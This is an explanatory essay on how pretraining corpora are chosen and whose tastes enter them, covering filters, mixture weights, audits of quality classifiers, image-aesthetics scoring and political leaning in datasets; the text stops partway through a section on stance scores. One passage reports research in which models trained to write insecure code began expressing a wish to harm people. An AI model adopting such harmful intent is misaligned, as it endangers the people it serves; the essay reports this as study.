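# Pretraining data selection and the values of the people who do it

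## What is chosen when a pretraining corpus is built, and who chooses it?

A large language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers make one by running trillions of tokens of existing writing through a neural network and adjusting the network so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The documents they use form the corpus. Data selection means deciding which documents enter the corpus, in what form and how often. The people who decide have tastes, philosophies and politics. One hypothesis is that some of these influence the finished model's character, meaning the traits, values and style it shows across many conversations. Whether this can happen depends first on what these people decide.

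### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power, and in it the model only learns to predict the next token of a large corpus. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in unusual detail, because the Allen Institute for AI, the American non-profit behind the Olmo models, publishes its training data along with the models. The team pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

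Midtraining is the last part of pretraining, on a smaller and more selective corpus. For Olmo 3 it used 100 billion tokens, under 2 per cent of the total. Other developers use more. Microsoft AI (2026) trained a reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, from scratch. Its midtraining used about 3.5 trillion tokens on top of 30 trillion, according to *MAI-Thinking-1*, finisky's blog summary of the company's technical report.

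Pretraining produces a base model. Given a question, a base model may answer it or add three more questions, since either could plausibly come next on a page. Post-training uses example conversations, preference judgements and rewards to turn the base model into an assistant. The stages can overlap. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, put sample instructions and worked reasoning into midtraining to prepare the model for post-training.

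### How a corpus is built

Most corpora start with Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web. In *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024) put it at around 250 billion pages in late 2023, with 3 to 5 billion more added each month. People who run a crawler choose where it starts and what it skips. Ettinger and colleagues ran their own crawler for academic papers, which obeyed websites' requests not to be crawled and bypassed no paywalls. For one midtraining source, they started it from hand-made lists of websites they considered valuable. According to finisky, Microsoft AI left out all open training datasets and any sources that break its responsible-AI policies.

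Text extraction then strips menus and layout from each page. Standard tools often lose formulas, tables and blocks of code, so a team has to decide which sites are worth handling more carefully. Microsoft's engineers kept Wikipedia in its raw markup, which took roughly three times as many tokens.

Simple rules remove most of what is left. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion web documents and kept 38.7 billion. Limits on length removed 40 per cent of the pool, limits on symbols 22 per cent, and limits on internal repetition about 13 per cent. A blocklist of web addresses for spam and adult sites, the rule with the plainest moral content, removed under 1 per cent. In the same pass, a classifier guessed each document's language, and the team kept only documents that scored at least 0.65 for English. The decision to build an English model, which takes up one line of the pipeline,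 is probably the largest cultural choice in it.

Removing duplicates then cut the 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. A person decides which copy to keep, and Ettinger and colleagues kept the most recent. Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) had tested both options at the chip maker NVIDIA. Their guide, *Data, Data Everywhere*, reported that models scored higher on average when the oldest copy was kept (60.5) than when the newest was (58.9). Ettinger and colleagues also note that heavy copying is a weak sign of quality, since people copy what they like. They chose to discard that signal so that they could later repeat documents according to their own quality score.

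That score comes from a quality filter. People pick examples of good text and train a small classifier to tell them apart from ordinary web pages. The examples determine what kind of writing scores well. For Olmo 3, they were explanations from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five and several collections of conversations with AI assistants. The team also sorted every document into one of 24 topics, including politics and adult content, and split each topic into 20 tiers of quality. This gave them 480 bins, and they could choose to include more or less of each one.

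Another model then rewrites some of the text. Ettinger and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to turn Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions, and Alibaba's Qwen3 to rewrite mathematical web pages. Synthetic text makes up about 57 per cent of their midtraining mix. They had to choose which forums counted as academic, which models would do the rewriting and what instructions to give them. Some of the phrasing therefore comes from another company's assistant, along with any habits that assistant has. Microsoft AI, by contrast, kept AI-written text out of pretraining.

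### Mixture weights

Once the documents are ready, the team sets the mixture, the share of training that each source gets. If source *k* holds *n* unique tokens and training passes over them *e* times on average, its share is

$$w_k = \frac{n_k e_k}{\sum_j n_j e_j}$$

Training minimises the average prediction error over all the tokens it meets, so this share is also the weight that the source carries in what the model learns. The size of a source in the wild therefore matters much less than one might expect. These are finisky's figures for five of the seven kinds of source behind MAI-Thinking-1:

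| Source | Unique tokens (trillions) | Average passes | Tokens in training (trillions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4 | 2.22 | 16.4 | 54.6% |
| Web text | 8.1 | 0.55 | 4.5 | 14.9% |
| Mathematics | 0.3 | 5.28 | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Books | 0.6 | 1.65 | 0.9 | 3.1% |
| Multilingual text | 8.1 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 1.6% |

Microsoft had 27 times as much multilingual text available as mathematics, but gave mathematics three times the weight in training. It trained on the mathematics more than five times over and used only about one in sixteen of the multilingual tokens. On average, each available token of mathematics therefore counted more than 80 times as much as a multilingual one.

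*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, by Sedova, Seto and colleagues, shows that a model hardly learns a scarce source if it sees too little of it, but that repeating the source too often brings shrinking returns and eventually overfitting. Microsoft capped any one dataset at eight passes, and Ettinger and colleagues capped theirs at about seven. Such caps limit how much influence a small, favoured collection can have. Wikipedia and Wikibooks held 3.7 billion tokens in the Olmo 3 pool, so seven passes would have brought them to 0.4 per cent of pretraining. They actually made up 0.04 per cent. A team with strong preferences has far more room to act on them by shifting large categories than by promoting particular works, at least before midtraining, where the corpus is small enough for a modest collection to matter.

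### Why data could shape character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a reason to think that a corpus shapes a model's character as well as teaching it facts and grammar. To predict the next post in a forum argument, a model has to capture how each participant writes, what they want and how they tend to react. On this account, pretraining produces a model that can imitate a great many personas, including real people, fictional characters and machines. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the persona users talk to. Marks and colleagues, writing on Anthropic's alignment blog, credit several earlier writers with the idea and set out to name it and collect the evidence.

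When researchers trained models to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests, the models also began to express a wish to harm people, though nothing in the code mentioned harm. According to the persona account, training on an answer makes the model more like the sort of speaker who would give it, and someone who slips security holes into other people's software is more likely than most to be malicious. Another experiment more closely resembles training on a corpus. Researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, even though it had seen only descriptions of this behavior and no examples of it.

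If a model learns to imitate the people in its training text, the corpus determines which speakers it can imitate, how common each one is and which traits go together in them. The raw web is already skewed towards some kinds of text. Parmar and colleagues classified more than 90 Common Crawl snapshots and found that homepages, news articles and blogs made up over 65 per cent of the documents, with very little conversation. A filter that drops blogs and keeps textbooks changes the range of people a model learns to imitate.

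All of this remains a hypothesis, and both experiments gave a model concentrated training on one kind of text, which is very different from changing a few per cent of a pretraining corpus. The account also doesn't settle how much the choice of corpus influences the Assistant. Since post-training selects the Assistant, two labs with quite different corpora could end up with much the same one, provided that both corpora contain enough of the right sort of speaker. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their model is, and in particular whether the underlying network has anything like aims of its own outside the Assistant. Tests of how much pretraining survives later training give more direct evidence about the influence of the corpus than the theory does.

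### Who makes the decisions

The Olmo 3 paper by Ettinger and colleagues lists what each of its 67 authors worked on. Ten acquired data for the base model and 14 curated it, which makes 19 people in total because some did both. A third list covers midtraining and post-training data together, and including it brings the total to 40. Two researchers appear on all three lists and are also among the five technical leads. So more than half of the authors worked on data in some way, but very few worked on all of it. The lists don't show who made the final decision when two people disagreed about a filter.

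It is not known how many people choose the pretraining data at the largest commercial developers; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published a number. Insiders' accounts differ. Will Held, who worked on the pretraining data for Meta's Llama 3 and 4, said in a Stanford lecture, *Data, Data, and Data*, that "many data engineers" collect and filter new datasets at a big company. Raffel, in *The Five Camps of Language Model Development*, thinks that many frontier models come from semi-isolated teams, one of which handles pretraining data. Nathan Lambert, one of the Olmo 3 authors, reconciles the two accounts in Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, which draws partly on off-the-record talks with leaders at frontier labs. He writes that companies can easily add people to acquire data and build tests, but can hardly add any to the group that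 makes the final decisions on data and architecture, because all the work has to be combined there. In his experience, the best core teams stay small as the company grows. His account supports the view that a few people make the final decisions and a much larger workforce supports them, but it is one informed person's judgement and gives no headcounts.

The *Order on Fair Use* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California gives a rare look at how a company chose books for training. The court issued it in Bartz v. Anthropic, in which three authors sued the developer of the Claude models over its use of their books. One Anthropic co-founder downloaded millions of pirated copies. In February 2024 the company hired the former head of partnerships of Google's book-scanning project to obtain "all the books in the world", and he and his team bought millions of used print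 copies to scan. Engineers then browsed the collection, sometimes opening individual books, to learn which languages and subjects it covered and whether the writers were famous. They copied the subsets they believed best for training, tried them out and revised the selection. Anthropic trained two models on different subsets, each a fraction of the scanned books. The court does not give the number of engineers. Anthropic handed over a spreadsheet showing what went into each mixture, but later took it back.

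Many of the people who choose pretraining data never worked at the lab that trained the model. Ettinger and colleagues took their blocklists from two earlier datasets, a set of sentence rules from a third, and their code classifiers from the company Hugging Face. Their examples of good text also largely follow the choice of an earlier open project. Any values that entered such a pipeline would come partly from people who worked on earlier projects, and would appear in other labs' models too. This makes it harder to attribute a model's character to the team that trained it. At the same time, Albalak and colleagues point out that large-scale data experiments are so expensive that the know-how is concentrated in a few organisations, many of which do not share it.

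### Test scores and taste

Engineers who build corpora would mostly say that they choose data by experiment rather than taste. They train small models on competing versions of the data, compare the models' scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and keep the version that scores best. Heineman (2026), an Olmo 3 author, says in the talk *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo* that looking at the data by eye catches spam and text that no human would read, but that experiments are needed to tell whether a legible document is useful for some task.

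There is substantial evidence for this objection. Parmar and colleagues reported in 2024 that mixture weights for English had most often been set by hand, following "intuitive perceptions of quality". They tested such weights against a mechanical rule that spreads the weight evenly and limits repetition, and the rule scored higher, 67.1 to 65.9 on one group of tests. Ettinger and colleagues went further and left the main proportions to a search. They trained many tiny models, each on a different random mixture, fitted an equation for each test to predict the score from the mixture, and solved for the mixture with the best predicted average. Results can also reverse at larger scale. At Microsoft, a mixture heavy in science text did better on science questions than one heavy in code at small scale, but worse at large scale, because two sources in the science-heavy mixture were too repetitive.

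But a search needs a target. Microsoft AI's *MAI Thinking 1 Data Summary* gives the company's purpose as "broad general-purpose coverage". According to finisky, the target its engineers optimised gave coding 50 per cent of the weight, science and mathematics together 35 per cent, general text 10 per cent and languages other than English 5 per cent. No experiment produced those proportions. When Ettinger and colleagues replaced their own test suite with one that stressed question answering, mathematics or code, the search returned a different corpus each time.

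In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues at Apple (2025) observe that existing selection methods rest largely on researchers' intuitions about quality, which the researchers adjust until benchmark scores go up. The Apple team made that aim explicit by selecting documents that resemble benchmark questions. Their method converts the questions and a sample of ten million web documents into lists of numbers that place similar texts close together. It ranks each document by its closeness to the nearest question, then trains a fast classifier to apply the ranking to the whole pool. By default, they kept the top tenth. Across more than 500 models, this selection matched a strong existing filter with less than half the computing power.

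The choice of target benchmarks also affected what the models could do. Models trained on data selected for the ten standard benchmarks did best on those ten but lost some broader ability, while models trained on data selected for 39 other benchmarks did well on both. Mizrahi and colleagues conclude that benchmarks "do not merely measure progress, they implicitly guide it". However, larger models worked best with less filtering, which is evidence against filtering having a strong influence. The best share of the pool to keep rose from 3 per cent for small training runs to a projected 30 per cent for runs a thousand times larger. If that holds at the frontier, the biggest models learn from more of the web than the small-scale experiments suggest.

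The choice of tests does involve judgement, but mostly about what a model should be able to do. The ten benchmarks in the Apple study cover areas such as school science, trivia and common sense. One of them, the broad examination MMLU, includes some questions on moral judgement, but none of the ten measures political stance or prose style. A team's politics are therefore unlikely to enter a corpus through the scores, but the scores would also reveal little if a model's character shifted as a side effect of the selection. The Olmo 3 search determined the shares of 24 topics, including politics, from results in mathematics, code and question answering.

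The objection applies least well to prose. The court found that Anthropic came to value books with "good writing" of the kind "an editor would approve of" most highly, because its customers wanted Claude to write well. *Project Panama* (Saueurs, 2026) reports, from unsealed papers in the same case, that executives looked for books that would teach the model "how to write well" instead of "low quality internet speak", though Futurism's *Low Quality Internet Speak* traces the remark to a single co-founder. The motive was commercial, and the engineers measured how different books affected their models, but someone still had to decide what good writing is before anyone could select for it.

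## What do filters for good writing and good pictures favour?

A quality filter selects web pages according to somebody's idea of good writing. A small classifier, trained to tell good examples from ordinary web pages, gives every page in the pool a score between 0 and 1. The builders then choose a cutoff and drop the pages that score below it.

The simplest classifiers use logistic regression, which computes a page's score *s* as

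$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_i w_i x_i)}}$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>* counts how often the *i*-th word or short phrase appears on the page, *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight it acquired in training and *b* is a constant. The result estimates the probability that the page came from the good pile. Truth, originality and skill don't enter into it. A page scores well when its vocabulary resembles that of the examples.

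### The rule behind GPT-3

OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 is six years old and a poor guide to current practice, but researchers have copied and audited it more than most. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, describes raw Common Crawl as lower in quality than curated collections. OpenAI cut 45 terabytes of compressed text down to 570 gigabytes. The filter's examples of good text came from Wikipedia, a collection of books and WebText, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to, while its examples of bad text came from unfiltered Common Crawl.

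According to the paper's appendix, the team drew a random number for each page from a Pareto distribution with parameter α = 9 and kept the page if the number exceeded one minus the page's score. Most numbers drawn from this distribution are small but a few are large, so even a low-scoring page had some chance of being kept. The team wanted this because it let in some text unlike the examples.

The chance of survival follows from the formula for the draw. The code calls a function from NumPy, a numerical library for the programming language Python, whose version of the distribution starts at zero and has the density

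$$p(x) = \frac{\alpha}{(1+x)^{\alpha+1}}$$

Integrating from *t* upwards gives a probability of (1 + *t*)<sup>−α</sup> that a draw exceeds *t*. With *t* = 1 − *s*, this becomes

$$P(\text{keep}) = (2 - s)^{-\alpha}$$

(The textbook Pareto distribution starts at 1, and with that version the rule would have kept everything.) The builders of an open corpus, *The Pile* (2021), adopted the same rule with α = 3, which is a good deal more lenient:

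| Score | Chance of being kept, α = 9 (GPT-3) | Chance of being kept, α = 3 (The Pile) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 30% |
| 0 | 0.2% | 12.5% |

On The Pile's data, α = 3 kept 24 per cent of the pool, and α = 9 would have kept 6 per cent. The Pile's builders chose 3 because it gave them the amount of text they needed. OpenAI chose 9 to match the scores its classifier gave to WebText. Reddit's votes therefore affected GPT-3 in three ways. They supplied some of the filter's good examples and set its strictness, and an enlarged WebText made up 22 per cent of training despite holding under 4 per cent of the available tokens.

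This much strictness may not help. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), Gao built training sets of 40 gigabytes each at six values of α between 1 and 8, so that only the severity of the filter varied. According to Gururangan, Card and colleagues in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), aggressive filtering made the models worse at later tasks. OpenAI's team had earlier reported that filtering improved predictions on a range of other texts. The two studies used different measures and data, so they may both be right.

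### What counts as a good example

OpenAI needed about 40 gigabytes of decent text for GPT-2, and built WebText to avoid the cost of choosing pages by hand. According to *WebText Background*, part of the notes to a later open copy called OpenWebText2, the company collected the pages linked from every Reddit post with a score of 3 or more, up to December 2017. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, introduced the result as a dataset of millions of web pages.

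WebText reflected the taste of Reddit's users. Gururangan and colleagues cite figures for 2016 showing that 71 per cent of these users were men, 59 per cent were between 18 and 29, and 43 per cent called themselves liberal, against 19 per cent conservative. In an open copy of the dataset, 1 per cent of the web domains supplied 75 per cent of the documents, with the BBC and the *Guardian* at the top. OpenAI's staff chose to rely on these users' votes, apparently more for convenience than out of sympathy with their views.

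By 2024, the pages that filters favoured had become more like an assistant's answers. DCLM (DataComp for Language Models), a joint project of many universities and companies, offered researchers 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl and 53 tests for comparing ways to filter them. The project's own filter took its examples of good text from instruction data (requests paired with an assistant's answers) and from Explain Like I'm Five, an approach Olmo 3 later followed. Its builders chose these sources because the resulting models scored best. The filter favoured pages that read like patient answers to questions. Developers want the finished assistant to sound roughly the same way, so training on these pages may give the model a little of that style before post-training. Any such effect would be small, and the DCLM tests were not built to detect it.

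Hugging Face's FineWeb-Edu, also from 2024, used a written instruction in place of a set of examples. Its builders had Meta's Llama 3, a language model, rate a sample of pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier to reproduce the ratings. They kept 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in the parent corpus, FineWeb. Anyone can read the instruction and disagree with it, which is an improvement on a set of examples when nobody has stated what they have in common. But the ratings also depend on what Llama 3 had learned to associate with education, and Meta chose the text it learned from.

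Newer open corpora mostly build on these methods. Ettinger and colleagues applied DCLM's sequence of rules, with small changes, to the 104 Common Crawl snapshots behind Olmo 3. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German-first model for phones, whose builders ran simple rules first and then a filter based on a language model. In the one snapshot for which they give figures, the language rule removed far more text than any later judgement of quality could. It cut 2.3 billion documents to 19 million, and further rules brought that down to 3.7 million.

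The documentation for *Dolma* (2024), an earlier Olmo corpus, openly describes the criteria behind its own filters and everyone else's as "inherently ideological". It cites an audit by Gururangan and colleagues, which is the main evidence for that claim.

### Whose writing gets through

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's classifier from OpenAI's description. They trained it on 240 million words from Wikipedia, books and the open copy of WebText as examples of good writing, and the same number from Common Crawl as examples of bad. The rebuilt classifier distinguished the two with 92 per cent accuracy. They then ran it on 910,000 articles from the websites of 1,410 American high-school newspapers. School newspapers suit the purpose because they share a genre and each has an address, which let the researchers match it to census data on its neighbourhood.

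Papers from richer, better educated and more urban places scored higher. The researchers ran a regression on 968 schools to estimate the effect of each factor with the others held fixed. The average score rose by one percentage point for every doubling of local home values, for every 17-point rise in the share of adults with a degree, and for every 14-point rise in the urban share of the county. The effects were modest, and all the factors together explained only 14 per cent of the variation between schools.

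Topic mattered much more. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher on average than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered an article's score by 5 points, and doubling its length raised the score by 9.

GPT-3's sampling rule widens these gaps. At α = 9, an article with a score of 0.30 has a 0.8 per cent chance of being kept. Moving it from an entirely rural county to an entirely urban one raises its score by about 7 points and its chance to 1.2 per cent, an increase of nearly half. Changing its subject from food to the election raises its score by 35 points and its chance to 6.7 per cent, eight times the original.

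The scores had little to do with other kinds of quality. Gururangan and colleagues compared the scores of 9,900 articles from factually reliable news outlets with those of 7,700 from unreliable ones and found no significant difference. On 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks, and the essay question made far more difference. Essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scored very well, while essays about whether to travel in a group, which tended to draw personal stories, scored badly. Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, poetry and plays scored below non-fiction and novels, and also below fan fiction. Some of the prize-winners came from the same collection as the filter's examples of good writing, which should if anything have raised their scores.

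Gururangan and colleagues call the pattern a language ideology, a sociolinguistic term for mostly unspoken beliefs about which kinds of language are proper, and argue that nobody can build a corpus without one. That seems right, but nothing suggests that OpenAI's engineers wanted more text from wealthy suburbs. They picked reference texts that were easy to get and widely respected, and that choice produced the social skew.

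In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied the question across a much wider range of writers. They found 10.3 million websites with a page describing the person or organisation that owns the site, and extracted topics, occupations and locations from these descriptions. They then ran ten filters on another page from each site: five based on models of good text, one set of simple rules, and four programs that detect English.

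Four of the classifiers differed only in their good pile, which isolates the effect of the examples. The researchers simulated two policies, one that keeps only the top-scoring tenth of pages and one that removes only the bottom tenth. A filter indifferent to the writer would therefore show 10 per cent everywhere in this table:

| Good pile | Topic kept most | Occupation or role kept most | Occupation or role removed most |
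|---|---|---|---|
| Pages linked from Reddit | News and media, 32% | Game developer, 43% | Home inspector, 31% |
| Wikipedia | Research and universities, 26% | Laureate, 35% | Wedding planner, 21% |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | News and media, 28% | Correspondent, 32% | Quilter, 25% |
| Wikipedia, Reddit links and books | News and media, 27% | Correspondent, 38% | Home inspector, 33% |

When the examples of good writing came from Reddit, the classifier also kept data scientists (35 per cent) and software engineers (34 per cent) at high rates. The classifier that used Wikipedia kept sopranos and conductors at almost the same rate. Each classifier favoured the topics found in its examples, which suggests that the Reddit result came from the choice of examples rather than from engineers favouring people like themselves.

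Several other suspicions proved exaggerated or wrong. The filters removed slightly more of the pages by people in less prestigious occupations, but a country's wealth made no significant difference. Lucy and colleagues had predicted that organisations, which have editors and budgets, would do better than individuals, but organisations did worse. The simple rules, for instance, removed 28.3 per cent of organisations' pages and 25.9 per cent of individuals'.

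Geography mattered most in the programs that detect English. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, partly because foreign names caused errors and partly because many of the pages did mix languages. Two other filters both used Wikipedia as their standard, but one was a classifier and the other measured how predictable a page's wording is, and their scores for different topics were only loosely correlated (0.38). The choice of technique therefore affected whose pages were kept, though it hardly seems a value judgement. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter alone, whereas real pipelines combine several, so the overall effect could be larger or smaller.

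### A list of bad words

Some filters use a word list instead of a classifier. Google's C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, comes from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. Its builders removed every document containing any entry on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". Staff at Shutterstock, a stock-photo company, compiled the list to keep such words out of the site's search suggestions.

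In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge and colleagues compared versions of the corpus with and without the list. The list had removed 42 per cent of the documents that a dialect model classed as African American English and 32 per cent of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, against about 6 per cent for White American English. It was also especially likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation. A word that a photo site avoids suggesting may be a medical term or a community's name for itself, but a rule that matches single words treats every use alike.

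The value judgement that entered the corpus here was made by Shutterstock's staff, who were deciding what should appear in a search box. Google's engineers reused it for a different purpose, and that reuse caused the harm. Olmo 3's blocklists, by contrast, apply only to web addresses, so they don't remove a page merely for using a banned word. C4's other rules also favour a certain kind of prose. They removed lines without closing punctuation or with fewer than three words, and documents with fewer than five sentences. Most song lyrics would fail these rules, as would much verse.

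### Pictures

Personal taste is easiest to trace in image models. LAION, a non-profit that the German schoolteacher Christoph Schuhmann founded in 2021, publishes very large collections of links to captioned web images. To pick out the attractive ones, Schuhmann built the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which estimates how people would rate a picture from 1 to 10. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) used code, data files and an unlisted video to reconstruct how he built it. Working alone, he chose its design "just from visual inspection" and used each of three sets of ratings once because that worked best by his "subjective taste".

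About 60 per cent of the training images came from an English-language photography contest site, where each had about 210 ratings. Another 34 per cent were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 AI enthusiasts, of whom the 50 most active supplied 87 per cent of the ratings. The remaining 6 per cent were logos rated by 18 volunteers. Most of the generated pictures and logos had only one rating. Since each image counted equally, one enthusiast's rating of a generated picture counted as much as the combined ratings of about 200 photographers on a contest entry.

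Buschek and Thorp, in *Models All The Way Down*, give different sizes for two of these sets but otherwise give much the same account. They looked up the contest site's 50 most active reviewers and found that, of the 41 who gave a location, 95 per cent lived in the United States, Canada or Europe. Averaging the votes narrowed the taste further. The researchers who first collected the contest photographs had noticed that voters disagreed most about unconventional ones, so they kept the full spread of votes. Schuhmann's model learned only the averages, so a picture that half the voters loved and half hated counted the same as one that left everyone indifferent.

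LAION used the predictor to select 1.2 billion images with English captions that scored at least 4.5. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on them. Buschek and Thorp report that Midjourney, a commercial rival, fine-tuned its model on a subset that scored 5 or higher. Researchers commonly consider an image high-quality if it scores at least 6.5, and only about 625,000 of the 1.2 billion score that high.

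Taylor and colleagues scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, and only 177 reached 6.5. Nearly all of these were paintings, prints or photographs by Western or Japanese artists. No work from the museum's African, Oceanian, Islamic or Egyptian collections passed. In a second collection, mostly of modern Western painting, 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a painter of Paris street scenes, scored 6.5 or more. One of the 762 works by Picasso and none of the 2,782 abstract expressionist works did.

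Taylor and colleagues see both an imperial and a realist gaze in these results. The preference for realism is beyond doubt, but cultural bias is harder to separate from the effect of the medium. Many of the museum's non-Western holdings are objects photographed in a display, and European sculpture and decorative art did almost as badly, with one success in 37,709. Among the LAION images, those with captions mentioning women were more likely than chance to pass the 6.5 cutoff, and those with captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely.

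In a later audit, *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) tested the predictor on photographs of 210 real faces, making the skin lighter or darker in steps. The score was near its highest for the unaltered photograph and fell in both directions. Changing the lightness of everything except the skin lowered the score about as much, so the predictor seems to penalise altered pictures more than any skin tone. The same test on AI-generated faces had shown a strong preference for darker skin. On real faces, the effect was a sixth as large and in the opposite direction. Xu's result fits the conclusion of Taylor and colleagues that the predictor comes closer to measuring photorealism than beauty. It doesn't address their findings about captions, since Xu altered only the images.

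Schuhmann made the final choices by eye, and Taylor and colleagues say that the result reflects his taste. But the ratings came mostly from hobby photographers, who could be expected to like crisp, realistic landscapes. Either way, a small and identifiable group decided what counted as a good picture, and a company trained a widely used model on the result. Neither audit compared the pictures that a model produces with and without this selection, so neither shows how the selection affects a model's output. Stability AI's description of a 2024 version mentions only "a wide variety of data", so nobody outside the company can tell whether the predictor is still used.

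### Books and the dash

There is no comparable documentation for prose. The court record in Bartz v. Anthropic shows that one developer sought out well-edited books, but it contains no ratings, scores or list of the books selected. Outsiders have had to infer developers' choices from the finished models. One popular attempt starts from the fact that many assistants use the long dash more often than most people do. The proposed explanation is that developers scanned large numbers of printed books in the early 2020s, many of them old, and that older books use more dashes.

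This is partly plausible, since Anthropic did buy and scan millions of printed books from 2024 onwards, and a model does learn punctuation from its corpus. But the court describes the books as used, which doesn't mean they were Victorian. Models were also trained on books before then, and books made up about 16 per cent of GPT-3's training weight in 2020.

The amount of book text is also a problem for this explanation. Books made up 3.1 per cent of the training tokens for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1. Even if books used dashes ten times as often as everything else, which is surely an overestimate, they would raise the rate across the whole corpus by only 28 per cent. But a model need not write like the average of its corpus. If post-training selects a polished, bookish persona, the model may also pick up that persona's punctuation. In that case the corpus only has to contain some books, and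 the people who run post-training choose the style, perhaps without noticing the dashes.

A simple, direct test of this explanation would be to train two small models on corpora that differ only in whether they include older books, give both the same post-training, and count the dashes in their output before and after it. Without that test, the evidence is only rough timing and a plausible story, which is much weaker than the documented path from a photography contest to Stable Diffusion.

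## Does the political content of a corpus carry over to the model?

Political content is easier to trace from a corpus to a model than punctuation is, because researchers can sort documents by whether they support or oppose a given policy. They can then question the model about the same policies and compare its answers with the documents. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues did this in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, revised 2026) for Olmo 3, Falcon 2 from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. They chose these models because their corpora share no named dataset, although all three draw partly on Common Crawl.

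### Counting left and right documents

The corpora are too large to classify in full, so the team drew random samples using reservoir sampling, which needs only one pass through a collection of unknown size. The method fills the sample with the first *N* documents, then adds each later document, the *i*-th, with probability *N*/*i*, replacing one picked at random. This gives every document the same chance of being in the final sample. The team set *N* at 500,000 for Dolma 3, the Olmo 3 pretraining corpus, and at 200,000 each for Dolmino 3 (the Olmo 3 midtraining corpus), RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) and The Pile (Pythia). They left out collections of code and mathematics and dropped documents in languages other than English.

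Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4-31B, then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Neutral covered both non-political and centrist text. If only one model labelled a document as left- or right-leaning, that label was used. If the models gave opposite leanings, Gemma's label was used.

| Corpus | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
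| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Midtraining, Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example conversations | Post-training, Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference judgements | Post-training, Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

More than nine documents in ten are neutral, and left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones everywhere. Both kinds often cover the federal government, climate policy and China. Left-leaning documents more often cover minority rights and affordable housing, while right-leaning ones more often cover taxes, guns and Christianity. The post-training data contains less political text, but that text leans much further left. Its common topics include stereotypes, diversity and respectful language, so some of these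 documents are probably an assistant's cautious answers rather than arguments about policy.

The labels are far from perfect. On 2,923 American news articles that people had rated by hand, the two models together found 59 per cent of the left-leaning articles and 75 per cent of the right-leaning ones. Because they missed more of the left-leaning articles, the true ratios of left to right may be higher than those in the table. They also labelled 14 per cent of the neutral articles left or right. That error rate must be far lower on ordinary web pages, since only 6 per cent of Dolma 3 was labelled left or right. But neutral documents are so common that mislabelling 2 per cent of them would produce about a third of all the left and right labels. Ceron and colleagues didn't measure this error rate on web text, because their second test, on 145 documents from an Olmo corpus, included no neutral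 ones. Their instructions to the models also followed American party lines, and gave "estate tax" as an example of left-leaning vocabulary, although that is the tax's legal name.

A second estimate used web addresses. The team classified 94 of the most visited American news outlets, each according to whether it published more left-leaning or right-leaning articles. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.09 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3 and right-leaning outlets 0.20 per cent. The list contains 74 left-leaning outlets and 20 right-leaning ones, so much of this imbalance probably existed in the news business before any filtering.

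The study's appendix also covers the corpora for Olmo 2, which the Allen Institute for AI built about a year before those for Olmo 3. Their ratios are 2.8 for pretraining and 3.1 for midtraining. If the same classifier labelled both generations, one institute produced both the most and the least left-leaning pretraining data in the study. The staff's politics probably didn't change that much in a year. A change of sources or filters is a more plausible cause, and it may have shifted the ratio unintentionally.

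### Scoring stances

A label of left or right is crude, so Ceron and colleagues also scored each corpus on eight policies. They had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, read the political documents and decide whether each one supported a policy, opposed it or did neither. If *S* documents support the policy and *O* oppose it, the corpus gets the score

$$\text{stance} = \frac{S - O}{S + O}$$

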